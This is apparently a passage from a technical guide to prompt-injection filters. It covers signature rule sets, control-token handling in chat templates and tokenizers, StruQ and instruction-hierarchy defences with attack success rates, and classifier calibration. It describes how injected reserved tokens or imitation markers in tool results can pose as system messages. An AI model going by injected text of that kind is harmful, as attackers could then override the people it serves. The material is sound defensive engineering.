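A team that keeps a backtracking engine needs a time limit, and has to decide what happens when a rule reaches it. Letting the message through gives attackers a way past the rule, while blocking it turns away legitimate users because of a badly written pattern. Sending the message for review is probably the best choice if such cases are rare.

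### Looking after a rule set

Rule sets grow as attacks and complaints come in; the one in CASCADE, a layered filter, has 93 patterns. Some matches are much stronger evidence of an attack than others. The guide treats a run of five line breaks as a sign of attack, but such runs also appear in text pasted from a document. Engineers can give each signature a severity weight and act only when the total reaches a threshold. If two patterns match the same phrase, adding their weights counts the same evidence twice, so it's safer to group related patterns and take the highest weight in each group.

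The guide gives such a formula, with weights of 0.3 for pattern matches, 0.2 for banned terms and 0.5 for similarity to known attacks. It offers no data to support these weights. If each part runs from 0 to 1, the pattern and banned-term checks together can contribute at most 0.5, so a filter that acts at 0.7 would never act on them alone.

An allow-list holds the exceptions. For example, a company that teaches security could exempt its own lesson on prompt injection. The safest exception covers one signature and one exact document, which the filter recognises by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the document does. Exempting every message that contains "security lesson" would let anyone bypass the filter by typing those words. Exempting people is risky too. The guide raises the pattern threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 for trusted users, but a trusted employee may well paste in an untrusted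 web page.

Each signature also needs an identifier, a version number and a note of why it exists, and the log should record which version fired. Otherwise nobody can explain a past block once the signature has been edited. The guide suggests caching each prompt's verdict under the prompt's hash to avoid checking it twice. After a rule change, the cache would keep returning old verdicts unless its key also included the version of the rule set.

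Regression tests check each signature against a list of texts that it must match and texts that it must not match, such as "You are right". Maintainers should add every confirmed false alarm and missed attack to the list, and rerun all the tests after each change, using the same normalisation steps as for live messages. Passing every test shows only that old mistakes haven't returned.

### Rules drafted by a language model

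Writing signatures by hand is slow. *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM drafts regular expressions from a task description and labelled examples. Once learned, the rules run without the LLM, and people can read, correct or delete them.

RuleChef rejects any pattern that doesn't compile or that matches generic text. It then runs the rules, groups their failures by type and asks the LLM for repairs. It keeps a repair only if F1 on held-out examples doesn't fall or precision rises. Each rule has a priority, and when two rules of equal priority conflict, the one with the higher held-out precision takes precedence. RuleChef estimates precision cautiously, using the lower end of a Wilson confidence interval, to reduce the effect of luck on a few examples. At the 95% level, a rule that was right 2 times out of 2 gets about 0.34, and one that was right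 95 times out of 100 gets about 0.89.

The held-out check improved F1 when researchers used RuleChef to find personal information in court decisions. For dates, case numbers and quantities, which have a regular form, rules from a single round of prompting reached an F1 of 74.2%. Repeated repairs lowered it to 63.2% without the check and raised it to 83.5% with the check. For names, places and other items defined by meaning, the figures in the same order were 7.4%, 38.2% and 44.4%. These are results from single runs, and repeated runs varied by about three points even on the regular items.

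The researchers wrote one sentence of criticism for each of three faulty rules, and the repair took 92 seconds. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7% to 35.6%, mainly because the repaired rule stopped matching case numbers as quantities. The other two categories improved by 3.4 and 0.6 points. A category that nobody had criticised fell by 2.7 points, which may be noise but is a good reason to rerun every test after any edit.

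Kovács and colleagues did not test RuleChef on attacks. On 200 bank customers' queries, its rules reached 97.6% precision but 61.0% recall, while asking an LLM directly gave 98% on both. Attack wording is probably closer to the items defined by meaning than to dates, and attackers, unlike courts, change their wording in response to a filter. The method looks useful for drafting precise signatures but much less useful for catching every attack. A person should check how long each drafted pattern takes to run, because a pattern that compiles can still be slow if it backtracks.

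### How a chat template marks roles

Control-token checks examine the prompt's structure rather than its wording. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, the application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A chat template joins the messages, adding control tokens that show where each one begins or ends and who wrote it. Many templates end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens and might otherwise continue the user's message.

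The markers differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct has markers around each user message, while Zephyr-7B has a marker that names each speaker. A team therefore has to match the filter's list of reserved strings to its model and update the list when it changes models.

OpenAI documents a more elaborate format, called harmony, for its gpt-oss models. Each message starts with a reserved token (number 200006), followed by a header that names the role, a second reserved token (200008), the content, and a closing token (200007). The role name is ordinary text. The word "assistant", for example, is token 173781, the same token a user would produce by typing it, and it works as a role only because it follows the opening token.

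Position matters because the model uses roles to settle conflicts between instructions. In harmony, system messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages, then tool results. If a web page fetched by a tool could introduce a genuine opening token, its text could start a new message with the system role.

### Refusing reserved strings or making them harmless

A string that looks like a control token becomes one only if the tokenizer encodes it as one. In tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenisation library, the end-of-text marker can become either the single reserved token 50256 or seven ordinary tokens for its brackets, bars and letters, according to the source code in Gemfury's *tiktoken / core.py*. The model receives different numbers in each case, even though the text looks identical on a screen. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers* defines a setting, `split_special_tokens`,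 that offers the same choice.

| Library and setting | Result when the text contains a reserved string |
|---|---|
| tiktoken `encode`, default | An error |
| tiktoken `encode` with `disallowed_special=()` | Ordinary tokens |
| tiktoken `encode` with `allowed_special="all"` | The reserved token |
| Hugging Face, default (`split_special_tokens=False`) | The reserved token |
| Hugging Face with `split_special_tokens=True` | Ordinary tokens |

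If a developer forgets the setting, tiktoken raises an error, while Hugging Face's library lets users write control tokens. An empty `disallowed_special` in tiktoken only turns off the error. Reserved strings then become ordinary text unless the caller has also allowed them, though the name can be misread as meaning that an empty value permits them all.

How reserved tokens are handled also depends on the function. In the copy of tiktoken on Gemfury, `encode_to_numpy` passes the encoder the full set of reserved tokens, regardless of which ones the caller has allowed. If the error is turned off, a reserved string would become the real token. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists a version 0.11.0 fix to how this function handles special tokens. Engineers should therefore test the exact function and version they use.

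Refusing reserved strings is simple, but some people have good reasons to write them. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, krzysztop asked how to get past an error caused by a chat marker in the files of a repository for learning about LLMs. Someone replied that the block was deliberate and meant to prevent prompt injection. Encoding the marker as ordinary text would have let the model read and explain the files without treating the marker as structure.

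A Hugging Face template can return one string containing both its own markers and the user's text. The tokenizer then treats a marker the same way whether it came from the template or the user. By default, it encodes both as control tokens, and with splitting turned on, it breaks up both. To treat them differently, the program has to encode each message separately or remove reserved strings from messages before it fills in the template. torchtune, a training library from PyTorch, has separate functions for encoding text and encoding a single reserved token.

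### What safe encoding guarantees

If a program encodes all outside text as ordinary tokens and inserts the reserved tokens itself, no reserved token in the prompt comes from outside text. This follows from how the encoder works, so unlike any signature, it holds even for attacks that nobody has seen.

"All outside text" has to include retrieved documents, tool results and file names. In harmony, the header of a tool result contains the tool's name as ordinary text, so the application should take that name from its own list rather than from a third party.

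The application must also not turn the tokens back into a string afterwards, because the reserved end-of-text token and its seven-token imitation decode to the same characters. If an application saves a conversation as text and tokenises all of it again on the next turn, an imitation can become the reserved token. Any such step requires another check, as does rewriting text after normalisation.

A simple test is to put a reserved string into a user message, build the prompt exactly as in production and count the control tokens. The count should be the same when a harmless word replaces the string.

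A gateway that passes strings to a third-party model can't run this test. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss through an API or a provider that they don't need to worry about the format, because the service handles it. The gateway can still search for the model's reserved strings and remove or reject them, but it has to rely on the provider for the rest.

### Imitation markers and StruQ

Safe encoding controls only which tokens reach the model, so the model may still follow ordinary text that resembles a marker, or a plain instruction with no marker. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with an early research system for applications that process outside data.

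In StruQ, the application supplies the developer's instruction and the outside data separately, and a front end joins them with five reserved tokens. Before joining them, the front end deletes any text in the data that spells out one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, as AWS's code does for tag characters. It also deletes every pair of hash marks, because the researchers found that markers made from them still fooled the model to some extent. This slightly damages harmless text, such as second-level Markdown headings, which lose their hash marks.

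The researchers then trained the model to expect this format. Half of the training examples were unchanged. Most of the others had an extra instruction in the data, sometimes surrounded by imitation markers, and a correct answer that ignored that instruction.

The StruQ paper tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B on 208 tasks, with and without the StruQ defence. Attacks that copied the application's exact markers succeeded 96% of the time against both undefended models and never against StruQ. Markers that differed slightly from the real ones succeeded between 61% and 93% of the time without the defence and at most 1% with it. Markers from unrelated formats also worked on the undefended models, in 29% of tests for Llama and 71% for Mistral. The undefended models used ordinary text as delimiters, so these figures don't show how often a model with reserved tokens would obey imitation markers.

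Reserved tokens may not have been the main reason for the improvement. Chen and colleagues also tried delimiters made partly or wholly of ordinary text, with the same filter and training. In all five combinations, the best attack with real or slightly altered markers succeeded about 1% of the time. The version with only reserved tokens gave the best answers on harmless tasks, but they were only slightly better than with plain text. Delimiters did far less without training. For example, putting plain quotation marks around the data reduced the success rate of the exact-marker attack only from 96% to 85%.

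StruQ was much weaker against attacks automatically optimised for each task. When a second LLM refined the attack, it succeeded 9% of the time against Llama and 36% against Mistral. A search that used the model's own gradients succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral, although few attackers have access to those gradients. Most of the tests asked the model to print one fixed phrase, which covers little of what an attacker might want.

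A few months after the first version of StruQ, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which Chen and colleagues describe as a generalisation of their own system. It replaces StruQ's two levels, instruction and data, with several, including system messages, user messages and tool results. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini, and harmony's ranking of five roles has the same structure. A model learns such a ranking in training and no tokenizer can enforce it, so the model may still follow an instruction in a tool result over a higher-ranked one. An imitation marker in a tool result is therefore worth flagging even after safe encoding, though users like krzysztop are a good reason not to block it outright.

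## How Platt and temperature scaling turn scores into probabilities

Unlike a signature or a control-token check, a classifier needs a threshold. Choosing one is easier if the score is a probability, because the operator can then weigh the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm. Raw classifier scores are often too extreme to be read as probabilities. Platt scaling corrects them by fitting two numbers on labelled examples, and temperature scaling by fitting one. Neither requires retraining the classifier.

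### What a calibrated score means

A filter's scores are calibrated if, among all inputs with a score of p, the share of attacks is p. With y = 1 for an attack and y = 0 for a harmless input, the condition is

P(y = 1 | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a filter gives 100 messages a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be attacks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no real model meets this condition perfectly, and that nobody can check it exactly from a finite sample.

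Some uses of a score don't need calibration. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) notes that in online advertising, uncalibrated scores are good enough to rank ads by their chance of a click but not to predict the number of clicks. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the most suspicious messages first needs only a ranking. A manager can estimate how many attacks arrived today by adding up the day's scores, but only if they are calibrated.

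Calibration describes groups of inputs, so it guarantees little about any single one. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. A model's scores could be calibrated on average and still depend this heavily on wording.

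Guo and colleagues define calibration slightly differently, comparing a model's confidence in the class it predicts with how often that prediction is right. For a filter, this version can hide errors. Suppose 100 messages score 0.9 and 80 of them are attacks, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are attacks. The model is 90% confident in all 200 predictions and right in 180 of them, or 90%. Yet both attack probabilities are off by 0.1. An operator who plans to use the score as the probability of an attack should check that probability directly.

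### How a guard model produces a score

Most classifiers first compute a logit z, which can be any number, and then convert it to a probability with the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.98 and a logit of −4 gives 0.02.

A guard model built on an LLM has no single output for "attack". It answers with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and to choose that word it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, use only the logits of the label tokens. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and v is the logit of "safe", the probability is

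p = e^u / (e^u + e^v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − v))) = σ(u − v).

The filter's logit is therefore the gap between the two label logits. If "unsafe" has a logit of 6 and "safe" has a logit of 2, the gap is 4 and the score is 0.98.

This formula ignores all tokens except the two labels. If the model gave 99% of its probability to other tokens, perhaps because of a confusing prompt, the formula could still return 0.98. An engineer can catch such cases by logging the combined probability of the two labels.

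When a service returns a probability but no logit, the engineer can recover the logit as ln(p/(1 − p)). Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling gives the same result with the recovered logit as with the original. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 have no finite logit, so Lan and colleagues limit probabilities to between 10^(−7) and 1 − 10^(−7). Rounding loses more information, because a service that rounds to two decimal places returns 1.00 for every logit above about 5.3, and no later step can recover the order of those inputs.

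### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) developed his method for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. He left the trained classifier as it was and fitted a logistic curve to its scores. For a score s,

p = σ(As + B).

The slope A stretches or compresses the scores, and the offset B shifts them all up or down.

A simple case shows where this formula comes from. Suppose that the scores of attacks and of harmless texts both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance v, centred on m₁ for attacks and m₀ for harmless texts. If π is the share of attacks, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of an attack at score s as

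ln(π/(1 − π)) + [(s − m₀)² − (s − m₁)²] / 2v.

The s² terms cancel, which leaves As + B, with

A = (m₁ − m₀)/v and B = (m₀² − m₁²)/2v + ln(π/(1 − π)).

For example, with centres at 2 and −2, a variance of 8 and equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, A is 0.5 and B is 0. A message with a score of 4 then has a probability of σ(2), or 0.88, of being an attack. If the two variances differ, the s² terms don't cancel and Platt's curve is an approximation. The offset B also depends on the base rate of attacks in the data, so the probabilities will be too high if the filter moves to traffic with fewer attacks and B isn't adjusted.

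To find A and B in practice, an engineer collects labelled texts and minimises

−Σ [tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the calibrated probability for text i and tᵢ is its target. With targets of 1 for attacks and 0 for harmless texts, this is ordinary logistic regression with a single input. It chooses the curve under which the observed labels are most likely.

Platt used slightly softer targets. With N₊ attacks and N₋ harmless texts, they are

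t = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for an attack and t = 1/(N₋ + 2) for a harmless text.

According to *Probability Calibration Trees*, these values follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. The attack target is the share of attacks after adding one attack and one harmless text to the N₊ attacks. It is 0.9 with 8 attacks and 0.995 with 200, so the softening decreases as the number of attacks grows.

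The softer targets matter most when every attack in the calibration set scores higher than every harmless text, because they keep the best A finite. With targets of 1 and 0, the fit would keep improving as A grew, and the curve would turn into a step with no probabilities between 0 and 1.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to B is zero, so Σ(pᵢ − tᵢ) = 0. The average calibrated probability therefore equals the average target, which is close to the share of attacks in the calibration set. If half of that set are attacks, the calibrated probabilities will average about 0.5 on it, however rare attacks are in real traffic.

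In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng prove that this minimisation problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a second-best solution. They also found that, on one of their two data sets, Platt's published pseudocode caused an average of 589 overflow errors per problem and sometimes returned a poor fit. Their rewritten version caused no overflow errors, and LIBSVM, a widely used library, has included it since version 2.6. They write the curve as 1/(1 + exp(Af + B)), so anyone who copies their A and B into σ(As + B) must reverse both signs.

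Calibration should use texts that were not in the classifier's training data. A classifier usually separates its training texts better than new messages, so a curve fitted to their scores would give overconfident probabilities for new messages. The machine-learning library scikit-learn can calibrate an already trained classifier, but according to its documentation, users must keep the training and calibration data separate themselves.

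### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their time were often overconfident. Training is part of the explanation. During one period of an image-classifying network's training, its error rate on test data fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss, a measure of how good its probabilities are, got worse.

Their remedy was to divide all the logits by one positive number, the temperature T. For a guard model with two labels, this gives

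e^(u/T) / (e^(u/T) + e^(v/T)) = σ((u − v)/T) = σ(z/T).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling applied to the logit, with A = 1/T and B = 0. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) describes it for any number of classes as a linear map with weight 1/T and no offset. The idea is much older than Guo and colleagues' paper. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 used the same slope to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little.

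Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a temperature T, which is the same as taking the T-th root of the odds. This moves probabilities towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1. For example, a message with log-odds of 4 has odds of about 55 to 1 and a probability of 0.98. At T = 2, the odds fall to the square root of that, about 7.4 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.88.

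The engineer chooses T by minimising the same sum as in Platt scaling, usually with plain targets of 1 and 0. With only one number to fit, this takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro show that at the best temperature, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average loss expected if the model's probabilities were correct. When a model is overconfident, its actual loss is much larger than this expected loss, and raising T closes the gap.

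The fit fails if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Lowering T then always improves the fit, so the best temperature is effectively zero and every score becomes 0 or 1. The calibration set is probably too small, although these scores would be correct if the classifier were perfect. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either smoothing the fit slightly or requiring T to be at least 1, which prevents scaling from making the model more confident.

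Temperature scaling also can't correct scores that are all too high or all too low. A tutorial by Flach describes classifiers that are overconfident about one class and underconfident about the other, so every probability has to move in the same direction. Suppose messages with a score of 0.9 are attacks 70% of the time, and messages with a score of 0.1 are attacks 3% of the time. Both scores need to come down, but a temperature above 1 would lower the first and raise the second. Platt scaling on the logit can correct both with A = 1 and B = −1.35.

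### What scaling leaves unchanged

If A is positive, σ(As + B) increases with s, so an attack that scored higher than a harmless text before calibration will still score higher afterwards. AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so neither method changes it. A negative A would reverse the ranking, which probably means someone has swapped the labels.

Any threshold on the raw score has an equivalent on the calibrated score that flags the same messages. For example, temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of the odds. A raw threshold of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, so the equivalent calibrated threshold is 0.75.

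| Raw score | Logit | Calibrated score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 4.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.97 |

Forgetting this step changes how strict the filter is. If an engineer introduces a temperature of 2 but leaves the threshold at 0.9, the message with a raw score of 0.98 will no longer trigger the filter, because only messages with a raw score of about 0.988 or more will.

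A threshold of 0.5 is a special case because temperature scaling doesn't change which messages it flags. A calibrated score is at least 0.5 when As + B is at least 0. With temperature scaling, this means that the logit z must be at least 0, as it was before scaling. Platt's offset B can move the boundary. With A = 0.5 and B = −1, a message needs a logit of at least 2, so the filter no longer flags messages with raw scores between 0.5 and 0.88. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear method that never changes which class a model predicts.

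Calibration therefore does not improve a filter's ability to detect attacks. When Lan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, its log loss fell from 5.06 to 1.10, but it missed the same 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 0.5.

Calibration makes thresholds easier to interpret. Shire and Kim's five almost identical classifiers needed very different raw thresholds. If engineers calibrate such classifiers on the same texts, a score of 0.1 should mean roughly a one-in-ten chance of an attack for all of them, at least on texts similar to those used for calibration.

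### Measuring calibration

The usual way to examine calibration is to sort the scores into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare each bin's average score with its share of attacks. A plot of the two is called a reliability diagram, and points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the comparison to one number:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |share of attacks in bin m − average score in bin m|,

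where nₘ is the number of inputs in bin m and n is the total.

The Brier score and log loss don't need bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², and log loss is the average of −ln p for attacks and −ln(1 − p) for harmless texts. Lower is better for all three measures.

Suppose that 100 messages each have a logit of 4 and that 88 of them are attacks.

| Measure | Raw score of 0.98 | Calibrated score of 0.88 |
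|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.102 | 0.001 |
| Brier score | 0.116 | 0.106 |
| Log loss | 0.498 | 0.367 |

The Brier score and log loss are both lowest on average when the filter's score equals the true probability of an attack. If the true probability is q and the filter gives a score of p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q.

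The second term, q(1 − q), is why even the calibrated messages in the table have a Brier score of 0.106. It measures the uncertainty that remains when the probabilities are exactly right, and only a classifier that better separates attacks from harmless texts can reduce it. A lower Brier score may therefore come from better detection, better calibration or both.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An attack with a score of 0.0001 adds about 9.2 to the log loss sum but at most 1 to the Brier sum. This makes log loss suitable for security, although a few mislabelled texts can dominate it.

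ECE doesn't measure whether a filter can tell attacks from other messages. If 0.1% of messages are attacks, a filter that scores every message 0.001 has an ECE of zero but can't detect any of them. ECE also gives little weight to bins that contain few messages. If only 1% of messages score above 0.5, an error of 0.5 in all those scores adds 0.005 to ECE, even though these are the messages the filter is most likely to block. Guo and colleagues also report the largest error in any bin, which would reveal this error.

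The choice of bins affects the result too. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin, so wide bins can hide them. Narrow bins contain fewer texts, so they can show gaps that are due to chance. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, a bin of ten texts that each score 0.5 will show a gap of about 0.12 on average. Two ECE figures are hard to compare unless they come from the same bins and the same texts.

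The three measures may also disagree. When Lan and colleagues scaled the scores of their LLM judge, its log loss improved but its ECE got worse. Log loss is the better basis for choosing between calibration methods because of ECE's weaknesses, and a reliability diagram can show where the remaining errors are. Comparing the filter with one that gives every message the base rate is also useful, because the Brier score and log loss look misleadingly low when attacks are rare.

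### Correcting for the base rate

Engineers often calibrate on a set in which half the texts are attacks, because a random sample of traffic would contain very few. The resulting probabilities are right for that mix and much too high for real traffic. Bayes' rule shows how to correct them. The odds that a message is an attack are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the score is among attacks than among harmless texts. If the likelihood ratio stays the same while the base rate changes from π to π′, only the first factor changes, and

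new logit = calibrated logit + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

At a base rate of 50%, the last term is zero. At 1%, the middle term is ln(1/99), or about −4.6. The message with a raw logit of 4 and a calibrated logit of 2 therefore has a new logit of −2.6, and its probability falls from 0.88 to about 0.07.

Without temperature scaling, the corrected logit would be 4 − 4.6 = −0.6, which gives a probability of 0.36. The correction turns the small gap between the unscaled score of 0.98 and the scaled score of 0.88 into a roughly fivefold difference. The scaling must come first, because the formula is valid only if the probabilities are right for the original mix.

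The formula also assumes that the calibration set and real traffic differ only in their proportions of attacks and harmless texts. If the harmless half of the calibration set consists of trick questions about prompt injection, while real users mostly ask about their bank balance, the likelihood ratio will change too, and adjusting the base rate can't correct for that.

A similar problem arises when an engineer fits a temperature to data with a different base rate from the classifier's training data, because temperature scaling has no offset to absorb the difference. If half the training texts were attacks but only 10% of the calibration texts are, the engineer can add a fixed offset of ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.2 and fit T in σ(z/T − 2.2). T is still the only number to fit. The fitted probabilities are then right for a base rate of 10%, and any later correction should start from that rate.

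### From a probability to a decision

*Beta calibration* (2017) argues that a classifier needs calibrated probabilities to make the best decisions when class proportions and the costs of mistakes vary. The calculation is short. Let C_FN be the cost of a missed attack and C_FP the cost of blocking a harmless message, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing a message with an attack probability of p has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is cheaper when

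p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack does as much harm as 50 false blocks, the filter should block any message whose probability of being an attack is above 1/51, or about 0.02. It should therefore block the message with a probability of 0.07, even though that message is probably harmless. The expected harm of allowing it equals 3.5 false blocks, compared with 0.93 for blocking it.

The decision depends on the base rate as well as the costs. For the same message and the same costs:

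| Base rate | Probability of attack | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 44 | 0.12 | Block |
| 10% | 0.45 | 23 | 0.55 | Block |
| 1% | 0.07 | 3.5 | 0.93 | Block |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Allow |

Blocking this message has the lower expected loss only if the base rate is above about 0.27%. An operator who knows only that attacks make up between 0.1% and 1% of traffic therefore can't tell whether to block it. For a message with a calibrated logit of 5, blocking has the lower expected loss across that whole range.

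The engineer can also work backwards to a threshold on the raw score. At a base rate of 1%, the filter should block when z/2 − 4.6 is above ln(1/50), or −3.9. This happens when the raw logit z is above about 1.4, which is equivalent to a raw score above 0.80. The gateway can then keep using raw scores, even though its threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a probability of only 0.02.

A third option is to send the message for review. If a review costs r and the reviewer never makes a mistake, review has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above r/C_FN, and than blocking when p is below 1 − r/C_FP. If a review costs half as much as a false block and the other costs are unchanged, review is the best option when p is between 0.01 and 0.5. The message with a probability of 0.07 should then go to a reviewer, at a cost of 0.5 rather than the expected cost of 0.93 for blocking it. Reviewer mistakes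 add to the cost of review and narrow this range.

When missed attacks would do serious harm, the threshold is very low, and small calibration errors near it can change the decision. A message with a true probability of 0.01 and a predicted probability of 0.03 would fall on the wrong side of a 0.02 threshold. An ECE with ten equal-width bins can't reveal this error, because it puts every score below 0.1 in the same bin. Narrower bins around the threshold would make such errors easier to detect.

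### Choosing a method

Platt and temperature scaling assume that a logistic curve with one or two adjustable numbers fits the data. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the texts by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever a lower-scoring group has a larger share of attacks than the next one. For example, if five texts in ascending order of score are harmless, attack, harmless, attack, attack, it merges the second and third and returns probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

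This flexibility requires more data. The scikit-learn 1.2.1 documentation advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 calibration samples because it tends to overfit. The steps also create ties between texts that previously had different scores, so AUROC can change. If the highest step is exactly 1, no base-rate correction can lower it, since its logit is infinite. Five texts are too few to justify such certainty, but a much larger set can also produce a top step of 1 if its highest-scoring texts all happen to be attacks.

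Guo and colleagues compared several calibration methods on image and document classifiers. Temperature scaling was usually the best on images. For a network that sorted images into 100 classes, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. The test most like an input filter had two classes, with a model classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The methods hardly differed on this test. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.65%. These results assume that new inputs resemble the calibration data, but attackers have an incentive to send inputs that don't.

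Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found that boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities of the methods they tested after calibration. A team that uses one of these older classifiers, which need less compute, can still get usable probabilities. The classifier's scores may not be logits, however, and Platt scaling is then a more natural choice than temperature scaling because its offset can correct the midpoint.

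Contextual calibration can be used on guard models when there are no labelled examples. The engineer gives the model a text with no content, such as "N/A", and measures the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". In the simplest version, the engineer divides each label's probability for a message by its probability for the content-free text, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. For two labels, this is the same as subtracting the content-free text's logit from every message's logit, which is Platt scaling with A = 1. If "N/A" has a logit of 1, a message with a logit of 4 drops to 3.

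Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration worked well for user prompts, while temperature scaling was more useful for model responses. Contextual calibration can remove a general bias towards one label, but it can't correct overconfidence in both directions because it doesn't change the slope. Engineers also need labelled examples to check whether it has helped.

As a rough guide, the choice depends on how much labelled data resembles the filter's real inputs:

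| Data available | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| No labelled texts | Contextual calibration for a guard model; otherwise use the scores only as a ranking |
| A few hundred texts, with few attacks | Temperature scaling, with T at least 1 |
| A few hundred texts with dozens of attacks, and scores that are all too high or all too low | Platt scaling with his softer targets |
| Several thousand texts with many attacks, and a reliability diagram that Platt scaling can't straighten | Isotonic regression |

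If two methods seem suitable, the engineer can fit both on one half of the data and compare their log loss on the other half. If the difference is small, the method with fewer parameters is the safer choice. The fitted parameters apply to one version of the classifier, so the engineer should store them with that version and refit them whenever the classifier changes.

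## Ways to combine rules with classifier scores

A gateway with both rules and a classifier has to combine their results into one decision. It can block a message if either one flags it, let a rule override the classifier, pass messages through a series of stages, or feed the rule matches and the score into one fitted model.

To compare these designs, suppose 100,000 messages include 1,000 attacks. A rule matches 40% of attacks and 1% of harmless messages. A classifier gives a high score (at or above its threshold) to 80% of attacks and 4% of harmless messages. The two often flag the same messages because the classifier has learned some of the wording that the rule matches.

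| Rule | Classifier score | Attacks | Harmless | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | High | 380 | 792 | 32% |
| Match | Low | 20 | 198 | 9.2% |
| No match | High | 420 | 3,168 | 12% |
| No match | Low | 180 | 94,842 | 0.2% |

The rule matches 400 attacks and 990 harmless messages, so a match raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 29%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by a likelihood ratio of 40 gives odds of 40 to 99, or about 29%.

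### Block if either fires

```
if rule_matches(text) or score(text) >= threshold:
    block
else:
    allow
```

This design blocks 820 attacks and 4,158 harmless messages, for a recall of 82% and an FPR of 4.2%. In general,

FPR of either = FPR of rule + FPR of classifier − share of harmless messages that both flag.

The combined FPR is at least the larger of the two individual FPRs, here 4%, and at most their sum, here 5%. Recall follows the same formula. If the rule and the classifier made independent errors, together they would miss 60% × 20% = 12% of attacks. They actually miss 18%, because the rule mostly matches attacks that the classifier already catches.

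Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, tested a filter for tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting LLMs to outside tools. Its regular expressions block a description on a match, and a neural detector checks the rest. Their reported percentages correspond to these counts for 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions:

| Stages | Attacks flagged | Harmless flagged | Average delay |
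|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 168 | 4 | 1.8 ms |
| Neural detector | 404 | 14 | 55.1 ms |
| Rules, then neural detector | 406 | 17 | 49.1 ms |
| Both, then GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 505.9 ms |

The rules caught 39% of all attacks but only 2 of the 28 that the neural detector missed, and they added three false alarms. If the two filters' errors had been independent, together they would have caught about 415 attacks instead of 406.

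The rules saved six milliseconds on average by stopping 172 of the 1,053 inputs before they reached the neural detector. But 41% of the 1,053 inputs were attacks. On traffic with very few attacks, the rules would stop less than 1% of inputs, and the average delay would rise to about 56 milliseconds, slightly longer than with the neural detector alone. A gateway can avoid this added delay by running the rules and the detector at the same time, but then the detector runs on every input.

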